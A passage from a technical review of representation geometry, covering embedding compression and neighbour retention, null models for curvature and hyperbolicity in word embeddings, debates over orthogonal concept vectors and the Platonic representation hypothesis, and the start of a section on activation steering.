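| MPNet | 0.13 | −0.09 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Nomic | −0.04 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

Dimension's correlation in MiniLM shrinks from −0.39 to −0.09, much as density's correlation did when dimension was added. Density also loses its advantage in the static embeddings, with its correlation in CBOW falling from 0.278 to −0.06. Across all the embeddings, adding density to the other predictors explains at most another 1% of the variation in retention.

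Dimension may still matter, because contrast is another summary of the same distances. In the example with the 50th neighbour fixed, contrast falls from about 0.10 to 0.06 when the dimension rises from 10 to 20. *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) treats local dimension as a measure of how well distances discriminate between points. Contrast may therefore account for much of the predictive power that dimension would otherwise show.

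Retained energy measures how much of an item's own vector the compression will keep, so its link with retention is unsurprising. It doesn't use neighbour distances. Because energy and contrast were added to the model at the same time, the results can't show how much of dimension's decline came from each.

### From lost neighbours to worse search results

Retention is itself a geometric property, and losing a neighbour may not change what a system does. If the 11th neighbour overtakes the 10th, the item loses a tenth of its retention even if the two were almost equally close. When Loganathan and colleagues instead measured how far neighbours moved in the ranking, the correlation with density in MiniLM dropped from 0.416 to 0.186. When they measured how well compression preserved the distances, they found no association with density.

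Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026), in *ANN Search*, show that losing true neighbours can do little harm. In image collections, they varied the share of an image's 100 true nearest neighbours that a search returned. As that share fell from 100% to 40%, the share of results with the correct label barely changed. They found similar stability when language models answered questions using retrieved texts. They attribute this to high intrinsic dimension, which creates many near-ties, so the replacements are almost as close as the originals. Neighbour retention may therefore exaggerate the damage from compression most for the sentences with the highest local dimension.

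Other results do link lost neighbours to model behaviour. Leszczynski, May and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, trained pairs of word embeddings on Wikipedia snapshots about a year apart, then trained the same kind of model on each. Pairs that shared fewer nearest neighbours tended to produce more changed predictions, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. But the pairs also differed in width and numerical precision, and increasing either one generally made predictions more stable, so these correlations don't isolate the effect of losing neighbours.

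The link also depends on the model. *Do We Really Need All Those Dimensions?* (Inkiriwang, Bölücü and colleagues, 2025) compared many ways of compressing embeddings. The share of neighbours preserved correlated with retrieval performance at 0.80 for the encoder E5 but only 0.20 for BERT. Both studies compare whole embeddings, so neither shows that the items that lose the most neighbours have the worst results.

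Loganathan and colleagues tested individual search queries on two collections in which people had marked the relevant documents. They scored each query by nDCG, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the results. On SciFact, which has 300 queries and 5,183 scientific documents, compressing MiniLM's embeddings to 32 dimensions lowered the average score by 0.192, and queries in denser neighbourhoods lost less. The partial correlation was 0.249 at 32 dimensions, with an interval of 0.129 to 0.354, and 0.142 at 64. At 128 dimensions, the interval included zero.

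The retrieval analysis gives better evidence about behaviour than retention does, but it doesn't control for local dimension. With the same encoder, MiniLM, that control removed nearly all of the correlation between density and retention, and it might also remove the correlation between density and search quality.

The result did not recur with GTE-small on NFCorpus, a medical collection with 323 queries. At 32 dimensions the correlation was −0.028, with an interval of −0.128 to 0.073, which excludes a correlation as strong as the one on SciFact. Density varied much less among these queries than among those in SciFact, with a standard deviation of 0.03 against 0.09, and a narrow range makes any correlation harder to detect.

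To test that explanation, the researchers looked at 150 SciFact queries with a similarly narrow range of density. The correlation fell from 0.249 to 0.105. Narrowing the range should by itself reduce it to about 0.08, so the result fits the explanation, but with so few queries the margin of error is about ±0.16. The collections also used different encoders, which could account for the difference.

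Density did not help identify which queries needed more dimensions. The researchers gave 128 dimensions to the half of the SciFact queries with the lowest density and 32 to the rest, an average of 80. This scored 0.062 lower in nDCG than giving every query 80 dimensions.

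## Word embeddings compared with random clouds of the same covariance

Quigley looked for structure in word embeddings by comparing them with four null models, one of which was random clouds with the same covariance. Two properties of the embeddings differed clearly from those of the covariance-matched clouds, but a third, which other researchers had taken as a sign of hierarchy, did not.

The study used released versions of GloVe and Word2Vec, both with 300 coordinates per word. The GloVe vectors were trained on counts of how often words occur near each other in 220 billion tokens of text, and the Word2Vec vectors were trained on Google News. Quigley sampled 2,000 of the 100,000 most common words in each, with equal numbers from ten frequency bands, and rescaled every vector to length 1.

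### Four nulls and a threshold

A null is a reference cloud that shares some properties of the data and lacks the others. Quigley used four.

| Null | Preserves | Removes |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Number of points and coordinates | Everything else |
| Covariance-matched | Mean and covariance | Clusters, curved surfaces and any other structure beyond covariance |
| Coordinate-permuted | The set of values in each coordinate | All relations between coordinates, including covariance |
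| Shuffled text | Word frequencies and training method | Which words occur near each other |

Almost any real embedding will differ from the isotropic null simply because its variance is uneven, so the covariance-matched null is the main test. It gives every coordinate a bell-shaped distribution, which real coordinates may not have, so Quigley also shuffled each coordinate separately across the words. The shuffled-text null takes more work because it requires training new embeddings.

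For each random null, Quigley drew ten clouds, subtracted their average value from the embedding's value and divided by their standard deviation. GloVe's curvature, for example, is 0.167. The covariance-matched clouds average 0.075 with a standard deviation of about 0.002, so GloVe lies 45 standard deviations above their average. A difference counts as evidence of structure if it reaches about three standard deviations in the predicted direction.

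The threshold of three null standard deviations is a convention, and probably too lenient. It allows for variation between random clouds but not between samples of words. When Quigley drew a second sample of words from GloVe, its curvature differed from that of the first by three null standard deviations. Allowing for this variation as well raises the threshold to about seven, though this estimate is rough because it relies on a single repeat.

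The participation ratio depends only on the covariance, so a null with the same covariance as its data must have the same participation ratio. This needs checking because rescaling the random points to length 1 slightly changes their covariance. GloVe's participation ratio was within 1.8 standard deviations of its null's, but Word2Vec's was 13 standard deviations above its null's. Word2Vec's null is therefore too concentrated in a few directions. That should lower the null's estimated dimension and raise its curvature, which would make Quigley's two main differences look smaller than they are.

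### Curvature as overlap between neighbourhoods

Ollivier-Ricci curvature measures how much the neighbourhoods of two nearby points overlap. Other studies use "curvature" for an unrelated quantity, how much a path bends from token to token.

Quigley linked each word to its 15 nearest neighbours. Each word can be pictured as having a kilogram of sand, half on the word itself and the rest divided equally among its neighbours. For two linked words, the transport distance is the average distance the sand must travel, by the most efficient plan, to turn one word's arrangement into the other's. The curvature is 1 minus the ratio of the transport distance to the distance between the two words. If the words are 1.0 apart and the sand travels 0.8 on average, the curvature is 0.2.

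The curvature is positive when the two words share many neighbours, because much of the sand is already in place. It is negative when the neighbours of one word lie on the side away from the other, because the sand has to travel farther than the distance between the words. *Geometric Evolution Graph Convolutional Networks* (2026) gives three examples: a single link between two dense clusters has negative curvature, a square grid has zero curvature, and a graph in which every point links to every other has positive curvature.

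Neighbourhoods also overlap in a Gaussian cloud, so a positive average means little without a null.

### Hyperbolicity as resemblance to a tree

Hyperbolic spaces have negative curvature and can represent tree-like hierarchies with little distortion. Gromov hyperbolicity measures how closely a set of distances resembles distances along the branches of a tree.

If A and B are twigs on one branch of a tree and C and D are twigs on another, the four can be paired in three ways, each giving a sum of two distances. Pairing A with B and C with D gives the smallest sum. The other two pairings both cross between the branches twice, so their sums are equal. In any tree, the two largest sums are equal for every set of four points. In other data they can differ, and Gromov's δ is half the difference. Quigley took the largest δ among 50,000 random sets of four words and divided it by the cloud's diameter,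 the greatest distance between any two of its points.

Jonckheere, Lohsoonthorn and Ariaei (2011) show in *Scaled Gromov four-point condition for network graph curvature computation* that no four points in Euclidean space are farther from a tree, relative to their diameter, than the corners of a square. For a square with sides of 1, the three sums are 2, 2 and 2.83, so δ is 0.41 and its ratio to the diameter is 0.29.

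However, a low ratio doesn't require a hierarchy. If all the points are equally far apart, the three sums are equal and the ratio is zero. Distances get closer to equal as dimension rises, so high dimension alone can make a cloud look like a tree.

Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues introduced the ratio in *Hyperbolic Image Embeddings* (2019) to decide whether data suit a hyperbolic space. Their version is twice Quigley's, so it runs from 0 to 1. The features of image networks scored between 0.17 and 0.26, which they considered highly hyperbolic because the values were much closer to 0 than to 1. But the ratio can't exceed 0.59 for straight-line distances. They compared the features with a tree, a sphere, a hemisphere and a disc, which don't show what a structureless cloud in hundreds of dimensions would score.

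Hasan, Ahmed and Roy (2026) still read the ratio this way in *Lorentz Framework for Semantic Segmentation*. They report ratios of 0.31, 0.24, 0.18 and 0.18 at four successive stages of an image network and conclude that the later stages are more hyperbolic. The four stages have 64, 128, 320 and 512 coordinates, so the rising dimension could also explain the fall in the ratio.

### What differs from the covariance-matched null

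The table compares both embeddings with their covariance-matched nulls. The last column gives the differences in standard deviations, for GloVe and then Word2Vec.

| Statistic | GloVe (null) | Word2Vec (null) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levina-Bickel dimension, 20 neighbours | 25.9 (60.6) | 27.2 (71.3) | −118, −125 |
| Ollivier-Ricci curvature | 0.167 (0.075) | 0.134 (0.052) | +45, +146 |
| δ divided by diameter | 0.095 (0.107) | 0.086 (0.100) | −1.3, −2.0 |
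| Most links to one word | 257 (195) | 113 (83) | +1.6, +2.6 |

The difference in local dimension is far above the stricter threshold. The estimator underestimates high dimensions, so 26 is not a literal count of coordinates, but the null was measured with the same estimator. Effective rank can't explain the difference, because GloVe and its null have nearly the same participation ratio, about 124. Nearby words in GloVe vary in fewer directions than expected from the spectrum of the whole cloud.

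Curvature is also well above the null, but it may not be a separate finding, because neighbourhoods may overlap more in a cloud of lower local dimension. Quigley found that the two statistics change together even in clouds without structure. When a random cloud with a spectrum like GloVe's shrank from 2,000 points to 50, its estimated dimension fell from 64 to 32 and its curvature rose from 0.07 to 0.23. Comparing the embedding with a null that matches its local dimension as well as its covariance would show how much of the curvature remains unexplained.

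The hyperbolicity ratio gives no clear sign of a tree. The two nulls score about 0.21 and 0.20, which is highly hyperbolic on the scale Khrulkov and colleagues use for image features. GloVe's ratio was 3.7 standard deviations higher than the isotropic null's, so random points spread evenly over a sphere in 300 dimensions looked slightly more tree-like than real words. A weak hierarchy is still possible, since both embeddings fell a little below their covariance-matched nulls. Quigley suggests pooling many samples of words to test whether that small difference is real.

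Forman-Ricci curvature falls when linked words have many links and rises when they share neighbours, so strongly negative values can suggest that words gather around hubs joined by bridges. Word2Vec has less of this pattern than its covariance alone would produce, with an average curvature of −25.9 compared with −38.6 for its null. Without the null, the negative average could be misread as evidence that the embedding has more of the pattern.

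### Retraining on shuffled text

Structure beyond covariance could come from the training method or from word frequencies. To test this, Quigley took the first 500 million tokens of English Wikipedia and made three copies, shuffling the tokens within blocks of 100 million. The shuffling removed each word's context without changing its frequency. Quigley trained GloVe and skip-gram, which learns by predicting the words around each word, on the original text and on every copy. This gave eight embeddings, each with its own random cloud of the same covariance for comparison.

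| Statistic | Original text (null) | Shuffled text (null) | Share of the difference that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram, dimension | 27.2 (61.0) | 71.1 (75.6) | 13% |
| GloVe, dimension | 32.1 (53.7) | 42.2 (38.2) | −19% |
| Skip-gram, curvature | 0.158 (0.057) | 0.175 (0.082) | 91% |
| GloVe, curvature | 0.105 (0.063) | 0.118 (0.156) | −87% |

A negative share means that the shuffled embeddings differed from their null in the opposite direction.

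Shuffling removed most of the deficit in local dimension, so most of the deficit depends on which words occur together. The remaining deficit of 13% for skip-gram may be a little low, because the shuffled embeddings have a participation ratio of 256 and their null only about 229, which probably makes the null's estimated dimension too low. But shuffling raised the estimated dimension of the skip-gram embeddings from 27 to 71, so a somewhat better null would not change the conclusion.

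The result applies only to dimension measured among close neighbours. Quigley also measured correlation dimension, over much larger distances. It too was lower in the original embeddings than in the null, but the full deficit remained after shuffling, so word frequencies and the training method are enough to produce it at that scale.

Skip-gram's curvature is harder to interpret. The shuffled embeddings had nearly the same excess, but their graphs were very different. Their best-connected word was linked to about 900 of the 2,000 words, compared with 74 in the original, and neighbourhoods overlapped because so many of them contained the same few hubs. The original embedding has no such hubs, so its neighbourhoods must overlap for some other reason, and the experiment can't show whether that reason depends on context. Someone who looked only at the average curvature would probably conclude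 that word frequencies explain it.

For GloVe, shuffling removed the excess, which suggests that the excess depends on context. However, the participation ratio of the shuffled embeddings fell to 11, and a Gaussian cloud with that participation ratio already has a curvature of 0.156. Quigley therefore treats the GloVe result as a bound rather than a measurement.

The geometry of embeddings can depend on context without depending on meaning. Quigley looked for dense clusters in the released embeddings and found first names, surnames, cities from news datelines, sports teams and their players, standard phrases from news agencies, and numbers. There were no clusters of colours, animals or emotions. The clustered words share a document format more than a topic, although two of the eight clusters in the Wikipedia embeddings looked topical. Removing the clusters left 73% of the curvature excess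 in GloVe and 91% in Word2Vec, and hardly changed the estimated dimension, so the clusters don't explain the main findings.

Vector length also affects the hyperbolicity ratio. Without rescaling, GloVe's ratio was 0.047, against 0.097 for its null, and one word had links to 1,553 others. The Wikipedia embeddings also had low ratios before rescaling, and retraining on shuffled text reproduced them in full, so frequency and vector length can make an embedding look tree-like without any hierarchy of meaning.

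The retraining experiment covers one corpus, with one original embedding per method and three shuffles. Its results apply to the released embeddings only by analogy, because Quigley did not retrain those. All of these embeddings are static, so the results may not hold for a language model's activations.

### Hyperbolicity in ten language models

In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured hyperbolicity in such activations. They gave ten models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, prompts on mathematics, programming, common sense and truthfulness. At every layer, they treated the vectors of a prompt's tokens as a cloud and sampled 2,000 sets of four vectors from it.

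Depth had the largest effect on the ratio. In Qwen2.5-7B, the median ratio was about 0.995 in the middle layers for all four kinds of prompt, and between 0.55 and 0.68 in the final layer. The researchers conclude that the middle layers are far from tree-like and that the final layers move closer to a tree. Training on code also lowered the final-layer ratio on programming prompts, from 0.676 in the base model to 0.438 in the version specialised for code.

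These numbers can't be the statistic the paper defines, which is δ divided by the diameter, using Euclidean distances. As the square shows, that ratio never exceeds 0.29, and Khrulkov and colleagues' doubled version never exceeds 0.59. The calculation must differ from the printed formula, and until we know how, a high value can't be read as distance from a tree.

There is also reason to expect the defined ratio to be low in middle layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that the length of a text's first activation vector can jump by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, so that one direction dominates the spectrum and effective rank falls. If one token lies far from all the others, each of the three sums for a set that includes it contains exactly one long distance. The gap between the sums is then tiny relative to the diameter, so the ratio is close to zero and the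 cloud looks almost perfectly tree-like.

Yang and colleagues divided by the diameter to remove differences in scale, compared prompts of similar length, and tested one model with random weights. They also repeated the comparison between the base and code models on text the models had written, using cosine distance, centred vectors and vectors of length 1. The code model scored lower each time, so the two models probably differ in some property of their distances. But they did not control for effective rank or intrinsic dimension, or use a covariance-matched null, so that property could be dimension.

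A random cloud with the same covariance would be difficult to build for a single prompt, which usually has far fewer tokens than the layer has coordinates. With so few points, Quigley had to blend the estimated covariance with that of a ball. On random clouds with no structure, this blending alone produced curvature differences of 2.4 to 5.1 standard deviations, a range that extends past the usual threshold of three.

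### Curvature and accuracy on unfamiliar images

Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, used Ollivier-Ricci curvature to predict an image classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar photographs. They saved copies of the classifier throughout its training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each copy, they built a graph of neighbours for each class and averaged the curvature. Copies with higher curvature tended to be more accurate on the unfamiliar photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.68.

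Two simpler measures correlated more strongly with accuracy than curvature did. Anisotropy, which usually means how unevenly variance is spread over directions, correlated at 0.93, and the length of the activation vectors at −0.91. The comparison is loose because the published *p*-values suggest that the correlations didn't all come from the same number of copies. Hazratian and Zia did not control for anisotropy, which is closely related to effective rank. By the partial-correlation formula, controlling for anisotropy would reduce curvature's correlation of 0.68 to zero if the two measures correlated at 0.73, but would leave the 0.68 unchanged if they correlated at 0.5.

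Training time is another possible confounder, because anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with accuracy if accuracy is also rising. When Hazratian and Zia chose a copy by curvature alone, they got one from epoch 60 (the 60th pass through the training images) with 71% accuracy, while the best copy, from epoch 199, reached 90%.

As controls, they shuffled the class labels, shuffled the features, and rewired the graph while keeping each point's number of links. The correlation between curvature and accuracy collapsed or reversed in every case. This rules out the number of links as an explanation, but not dimension. After any of these changes, the graph no longer describes the activation cloud of a single class, so the correlation would disappear even if curvature only reflected that cloud's dimension.

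Whitening comes closest to a control for dimension. It rescales the principal directions to equal variance, which gives every copy the same effective rank if each keeps the same number of directions. Hazratian and Zia state that their main trends held after whitening, but they don't give the correlation. Each graph also describes only one class, and a single class's cloud can still change in dimension after the whole cloud is whitened.

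## Orthogonal concepts and converging models: findings that high dimension can produce

A language model stores an unembedding vector for every token in its vocabulary. It scores a token as the possible next one by taking the dot product of that token's vector with the final activation vector of the text so far. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 unembedding vectors with 2,048 coordinates each. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) reported that these vectors encode hierarchies of meaning as right angles. For example, the direction that distinguishes mammals from other animals is perpendicular to the direction for animals in general.

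In their theory, adding the "animal" vector to the final activation should make animal words more likely without changing the relative probabilities of mammal and bird words. Adding a vector changes each token's score by the dot product of that vector and the token's unembedding vector, so all animal words must have the same dot product with the animal vector. For all other words, the dot product should be zero.

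Park and colleagues prove from this that a parent concept's vector is perpendicular to the difference between a child's vector and its own, so animal · (mammal − animal) = 0. It is also perpendicular to the difference between two children, such as bird − mammal. The vectors of a category's members form the corners of a polytope, which is a triangle for three members and a tetrahedron for four.

### Whitening raises effective rank to its maximum

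A model's behaviour doesn't determine the angles between its unembedding vectors. If we multiply the vectors by an invertible matrix and the final activations by the inverse of its transpose, the dot products between them, and so the predictions, stay the same, but the angles can change. Park and colleagues therefore had to choose a matrix. They wanted concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's gender and its language, to be perpendicular. To approximate this, they used whitening, which subtracts the mean vector and rescales the principal directions so that each has a variance of 1.

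Whitening matters here because the child–parent cosines were not close to zero when the mean was subtracted without rescaling. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives a separate argument for whitening. Its sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking vectors into interpretable parts, produced no meaningful ones from unwhitened unembedding vectors.

Whitening makes all 2,048 eigenvalues equal, so the participation ratio, the entropy rank and the stable rank all reach their maximum of 2,048. The participation ratio sets the typical cosine between two tokens, which is then about 0.02. We should therefore expect nearly perpendicular vectors after whitening any matrix of this width, trained or not. Particular pairs, such as "cat" and "dog", can still be similar.

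### Nonsense categories and untrained matrices

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, repeated the analysis with categories that should not have this geometry. One set contained emotions, including opposites such as joy and sadness. Another contained five nonsense categories, each with around a hundred unrelated objects. Both sets produced right angles and polytopes like those of the animal categories. The animal categories also produced them with a random, untrained unembedding matrix. The researchers concluded that whitening a high-dimensional space makes almost everything in it almost orthogonal.

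The objection shows that the polytopes aren't evidence of meaning. Any three points that aren't on a line form a triangle, and in 2,048 dimensions a handful of random points will practically always be the corners of a polytope. Kiho Park replied that the contribution was to give concept vectors a definite length, which predicts that the words in a category cluster at its corner. That is a stronger claim, and nonsense categories should fail a test of it on words that weren't used to estimate the vectors.

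High dimension explains only some of the right angles between concept vectors. If the vectors for animal, bird and mammal were random, they would all be nearly perpendicular to one another, so animal would also be nearly perpendicular to bird − mammal. But animal would not be perpendicular to mammal − animal, because animal is subtracted in that difference. If animal and mammal were perpendicular and equal in length, the cosine between animal and mammal − animal would be −1/√2, or about −0.71. When Park and colleagues replaced each concept's parent with a random concept, the cosine did move far from zero.

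The nonsense hierarchies produce a right angle because the parent and child share words. Suppose six token vectors have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular. Let the parent vector be the average of all six and the child vector the average of any three. The parent's dot products with the child and with itself are both 1/6, so parent · (child − parent) is zero whatever the tokens mean. Park and colleagues derive the same result for random vectors and confirm it by shuffling the unembedding vectors among the words, which leaves the cosines between parent and (child − parent) close to zero.

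### What the added baselines show

Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the team added several in a second version of the paper. To reduce the overlap between parent and child concepts, they estimated each one from a separate random 70% of its words. The cosines stayed close to zero with the real vectors but fell to around −0.2 with the shuffled ones. The team took this as evidence that the right angles reflect meaning.

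Perpendicular token vectors should give a value near −0.2. If a parent has *N* words, its dot product with itself rises from 1/*N* to 1/(0.7*N*) when the average covers only 70% of them, while its expected dot product with the child stays at 1/*N*. For a child with half the parent's words, the cosine is then −0.24. This shift does not occur in the real vectors if the words in a category share a sizeable component, since any 70% of them will contain it.

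The test therefore shows that the words in a category point partly in the same direction, which is a weaker claim than that the model encodes hierarchy as right angles. When a parent's words divide among its children, the parent's average is a weighted average of the children's averages. In any cloud of points, the children's dot products with the parent must then average out, with the same weights, to the parent's dot product with itself. Right angles hold on average by arithmetic, so the model's knowledge of the hierarchy can appear only in how little the individual children depart from them. This result holds only approximately for the paper's estimator, which doesn't take plain averages but also gives more weight to directions in which a category's words vary little.

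The stronger evidence comes from words left out of the estimate. Park and colleagues used 70% of each concept's words to estimate a vector for each of 593 noun concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They then measured how far the other 30% extended along that vector. The theory predicts a value of 1 for these held-out words and 0 for unrelated ones, and the averages were close to these predictions. With shuffled vectors, the average for the held-out words also fell to about 0. Sibling concepts such as bird and mammal had similar vectors too, but shuffling removed the similarity, and the critique does not undermine either finding.

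The vectors for joy and sadness were also not perpendicular. Park pointed out that the critics had plotted joy words without estimating a vector for joy. Estimating both vectors from the critics' word lists gave a cosine of 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random vectors. The theory allows for this, since both vectors would share a component for emotion.

Park and colleagues calculated that adding a vector of length 1 in the direction from "plant" to "animal" would raise the model's preference for animal words over plant words, measured as the difference between their scores, by 5.1 on average. It would change the preference for reptiles over mammals by −0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The small effect on mammals and reptiles is no evidence of a special arrangement, because after whitening, a random direction of length 1 changes the difference between two random tokens'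 scores by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4.

The two sides' baselines control different things. An untrained matrix has the same width as Gemma's and, after whitening, the same effective rank. Shuffling is stricter because it reassigns the words without moving the points, which keeps ambient dimension, effective rank and intrinsic dimension fixed.

### Hierarchy from word co-occurrence

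Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simple explanation for the remaining geometry. Words closer together in WordNet appear near each other more often in text. Nava and Wyart fitted a curve in which co-occurrence falls exponentially with distance in the hierarchy, and built embeddings from that curve alone. In these embeddings, as in Gemma, the child–parent cosines were close to zero and the cosines with shuffled parents were not. A model therefore doesn't need a mechanism specifically for hierarchies to produce this geometry.

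Their theory also predicts that the leading principal directions separate broad branches first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. Gemma's vectors matched this prediction better than vectors with shuffled labels, both with and without whitening, so whitening can't have created that part of the geometry.

The right angles did not recur for mathematical concepts. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, estimated concept vectors from a language model's activations on texts about structures such as groups and rings. A structure's parent is a more general structure that includes it. Even with Park's estimator, the parent's vector was not perpendicular to the difference between the child's and parent's vectors. Each concept had its own set of texts, so overlap between the sets could not produce a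 right angle arithmetically. But activations on whole texts differ from unembedding vectors in many ways, so this result limits the scope of the original claim more than it contradicts it.

### Unrelated networks can have high similarity scores

Dimension can also make two networks look alike. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some process images and others text. Their evidence was that similarity scores between vision and language models rise with the language model's capability. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested whether width and depth could explain that rise.

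They used two main kinds of score to compare how two networks represent the same *n* inputs. Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, measures global similarity. For each network, one subtracts the mean from the activations and makes an *n* × *n* table of the dot products between inputs. CKA is the cosine between the two tables. Mutual nearest neighbours measures local similarity as the share of an input's ten nearest neighbours in one network that are also among its ten nearest in the other.

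CKA is above zero even for unrelated networks. The true covariance between a coordinate of one such network and a coordinate of the other is zero, but an estimate from *n* inputs usually differs from zero by chance. If each coordinate has a variance of 1, the squared error averages 1/(*n* − 1). Networks of widths *d*₁ and *d*₂ have *d*₁*d*₂ such pairs of coordinates, so the squared errors sum to about *d*₁*d*₂/(*n* − 1). CKA divides this sum by a measure of each network's own spread, which grows more slowly with width. For unrelated networks with independent coordinates and widths well below *n*, CKA is therefore roughly the width divided by the number of inputs.

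*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) traces the problem to the table entries that pair an input with itself. An unbiased version of CKA largely removes the similarity between unrelated random representations. The same self-pairs make the participation ratio too low in small samples, and the two errors are closely connected. Averaged over every possible way of pairing one network's inputs with the other's, CKA is exactly

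average chance CKA = √(PR₁ × PR₂) / (*n* − 1),

where PR₁ and PR₂ are the participation ratios computed from the *n* inputs without correction. This follows because the average product of two centred tables depends only on the sums of their diagonals. Effective rank therefore sets the chance level, even though Gröger and colleagues call the problem a width confounder. In their derivation and synthetic tests the coordinates are independent and equally variable, so a wider network also has a higher effective rank. In a real network, a wide layer can have a low effective rank and hence a low chance score.

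The table gives approximate chance scores for 1,024 inputs and two unrelated Gaussian clouds of the same kind.

| Each cloud | Chance CKA | Chance share of common neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Width 192, flat spectrum | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Width 1,024, flat spectrum | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Width 8,192, flat spectrum | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Any width, true participation ratio of 25 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The share of common neighbours expected by chance is 10/1,023 in every row, because in unrelated networks each of the other 1,023 inputs is equally likely to be among an input's ten nearest neighbours.

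### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level directly. They keep both networks' activations but shuffle the order of one set, so that each image is paired with a random text, and compute the score again. In their synthetic tests, they did this 200 times. The threshold is roughly the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, and the calibrated score is

(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

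or zero if the score is below the threshold. A raw CKA of 0.60 becomes 0.20 if the threshold is 0.50, and 0.56 if it is 0.10. Both clouds keep their shape during the shuffling, so the threshold reflects their actual width, effective rank and intrinsic dimension.

Depth also inflates the scores. Researchers often don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, and two 32-layer networks give 1,024. If the chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average in the first case and 3.2 in the second. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still grows with depth.

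To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to every layer of one network, recompute all the comparisons and record the highest score. They repeat this with different shuffles and use the recorded scores to set the threshold. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result did not remove the inflation in their synthetic tests.

### Neighbours converge more clearly than global geometry

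They then repeated the original analysis with 1,024 image–text pairs and 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability. Procrustes measures how closely one cloud of points fits the other after the best rotation, and CKNNA is a version of CKA restricted to near neighbours.

| Score | Kind | Before calibration | After calibration |
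|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Global | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | Global | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Local | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | Local | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the global convergence came largely from the networks' width and depth. They propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on which inputs are neighbours. The distances between those neighbours did not converge. A version of CKA that counts mainly close pairs showed no alignment after calibration. Comparisons between video and language models showed a similar contrast, but neighbour agreement rose with language-model capability only for the two largest video models.

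After calibration, the correlation between capability and CKA is still 0.45, so capability accounts for about 20% of the variation in CKA, compared with 74% before. The 204 combinations reuse the same models, and the language models come from only three families, so the remaining correlation is much less certain than it would be with 204 independent cases. Gröger and colleagues describe their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one. Sharing neighbours is necessary for networks to have the same global geometry, but not sufficient.

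### Is global convergence ruled out?

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating a maximum over layers can by itself remove the upward trend in CKA, which leaves global convergence an open question.

The formula for chance CKA suggests one way this could happen. Suppose one pair of layers has a high effective rank and a chance score of 0.60, while another pair has a chance score of 0.10 and a real score of 0.62. The first pair raises the threshold for the maximum to at least about 0.60, so the calibrated score is at most 0.05, although the second pair would get about 0.58 on its own. Gröger and colleagues' bound on the effect of depth assumes that all pairs of layers have the same average chance score, which won't hold if effective rank varies between layers. Measuring each pair against its own chance distribution, then calibrating the maximum of the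 results, would avoid the problem.

CKA and mutual nearest neighbours also differ in two ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. CKA is global and depends on distances, while mutual nearest neighbours is local and depends only on which points are closest. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates the two differences by adding a global measure that considers only which points are connected, along with versions of that measure and of mutual nearest neighbours that take distances into account. Its subtitle, *Structure over Geometry*, suggests that models converge more in which points are connected than in the distances between them.

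Intrinsic dimension may confound the evidence for local convergence. The chance level of neighbour agreement doesn't depend on dimension, but the agreement between related networks can. When intrinsic dimension is high, many points are almost equally close to a given point, so small differences between two networks will change many of its nearest neighbours, as compression does in text embeddings. If more capable models had lower intrinsic dimension, their neighbour agreement could rise even if the differences between networks stayed as large. Shuffling can't detect this effect, because shuffled networks share neighbours only by chance at any dimension. Comparing pairs of models with similar intrinsic dimension would test for it.

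## Steering language models: does activation geometry predict the effect?

Activation steering pushes a language model's output towards a behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, without changing its weights. The steering vector *v* is usually the average difference between two sets of activations, such as those for the same questions paired with agreeable or disagreeable answers. The researcher replaces each activation *h* at a chosen layer with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength and a negative α steers away from the behaviour.

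Steering works well for some behaviours and layers and badly for others, and testing each one takes a lot of work. Several studies claim that geometry measured beforehand predicts how well steering will work, or what else it will change. There is good evidence that steering's success depends on how well separated the two sets of activations are, but none of these studies tests whether this holds when comparing activation clouds of equal effective rank.

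### Separation and steering success

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 38 multiple-choice datasets, of which 26 covered personality and opinions, seven covered safety and five covered truth. They computed the steering vector and the geometric measures from half of each dataset and tested the steering on the other half. They subtracted the model's score for the other answer from its score for the desired answer, and measured steerability as the slope of this difference against the steering multiplier.

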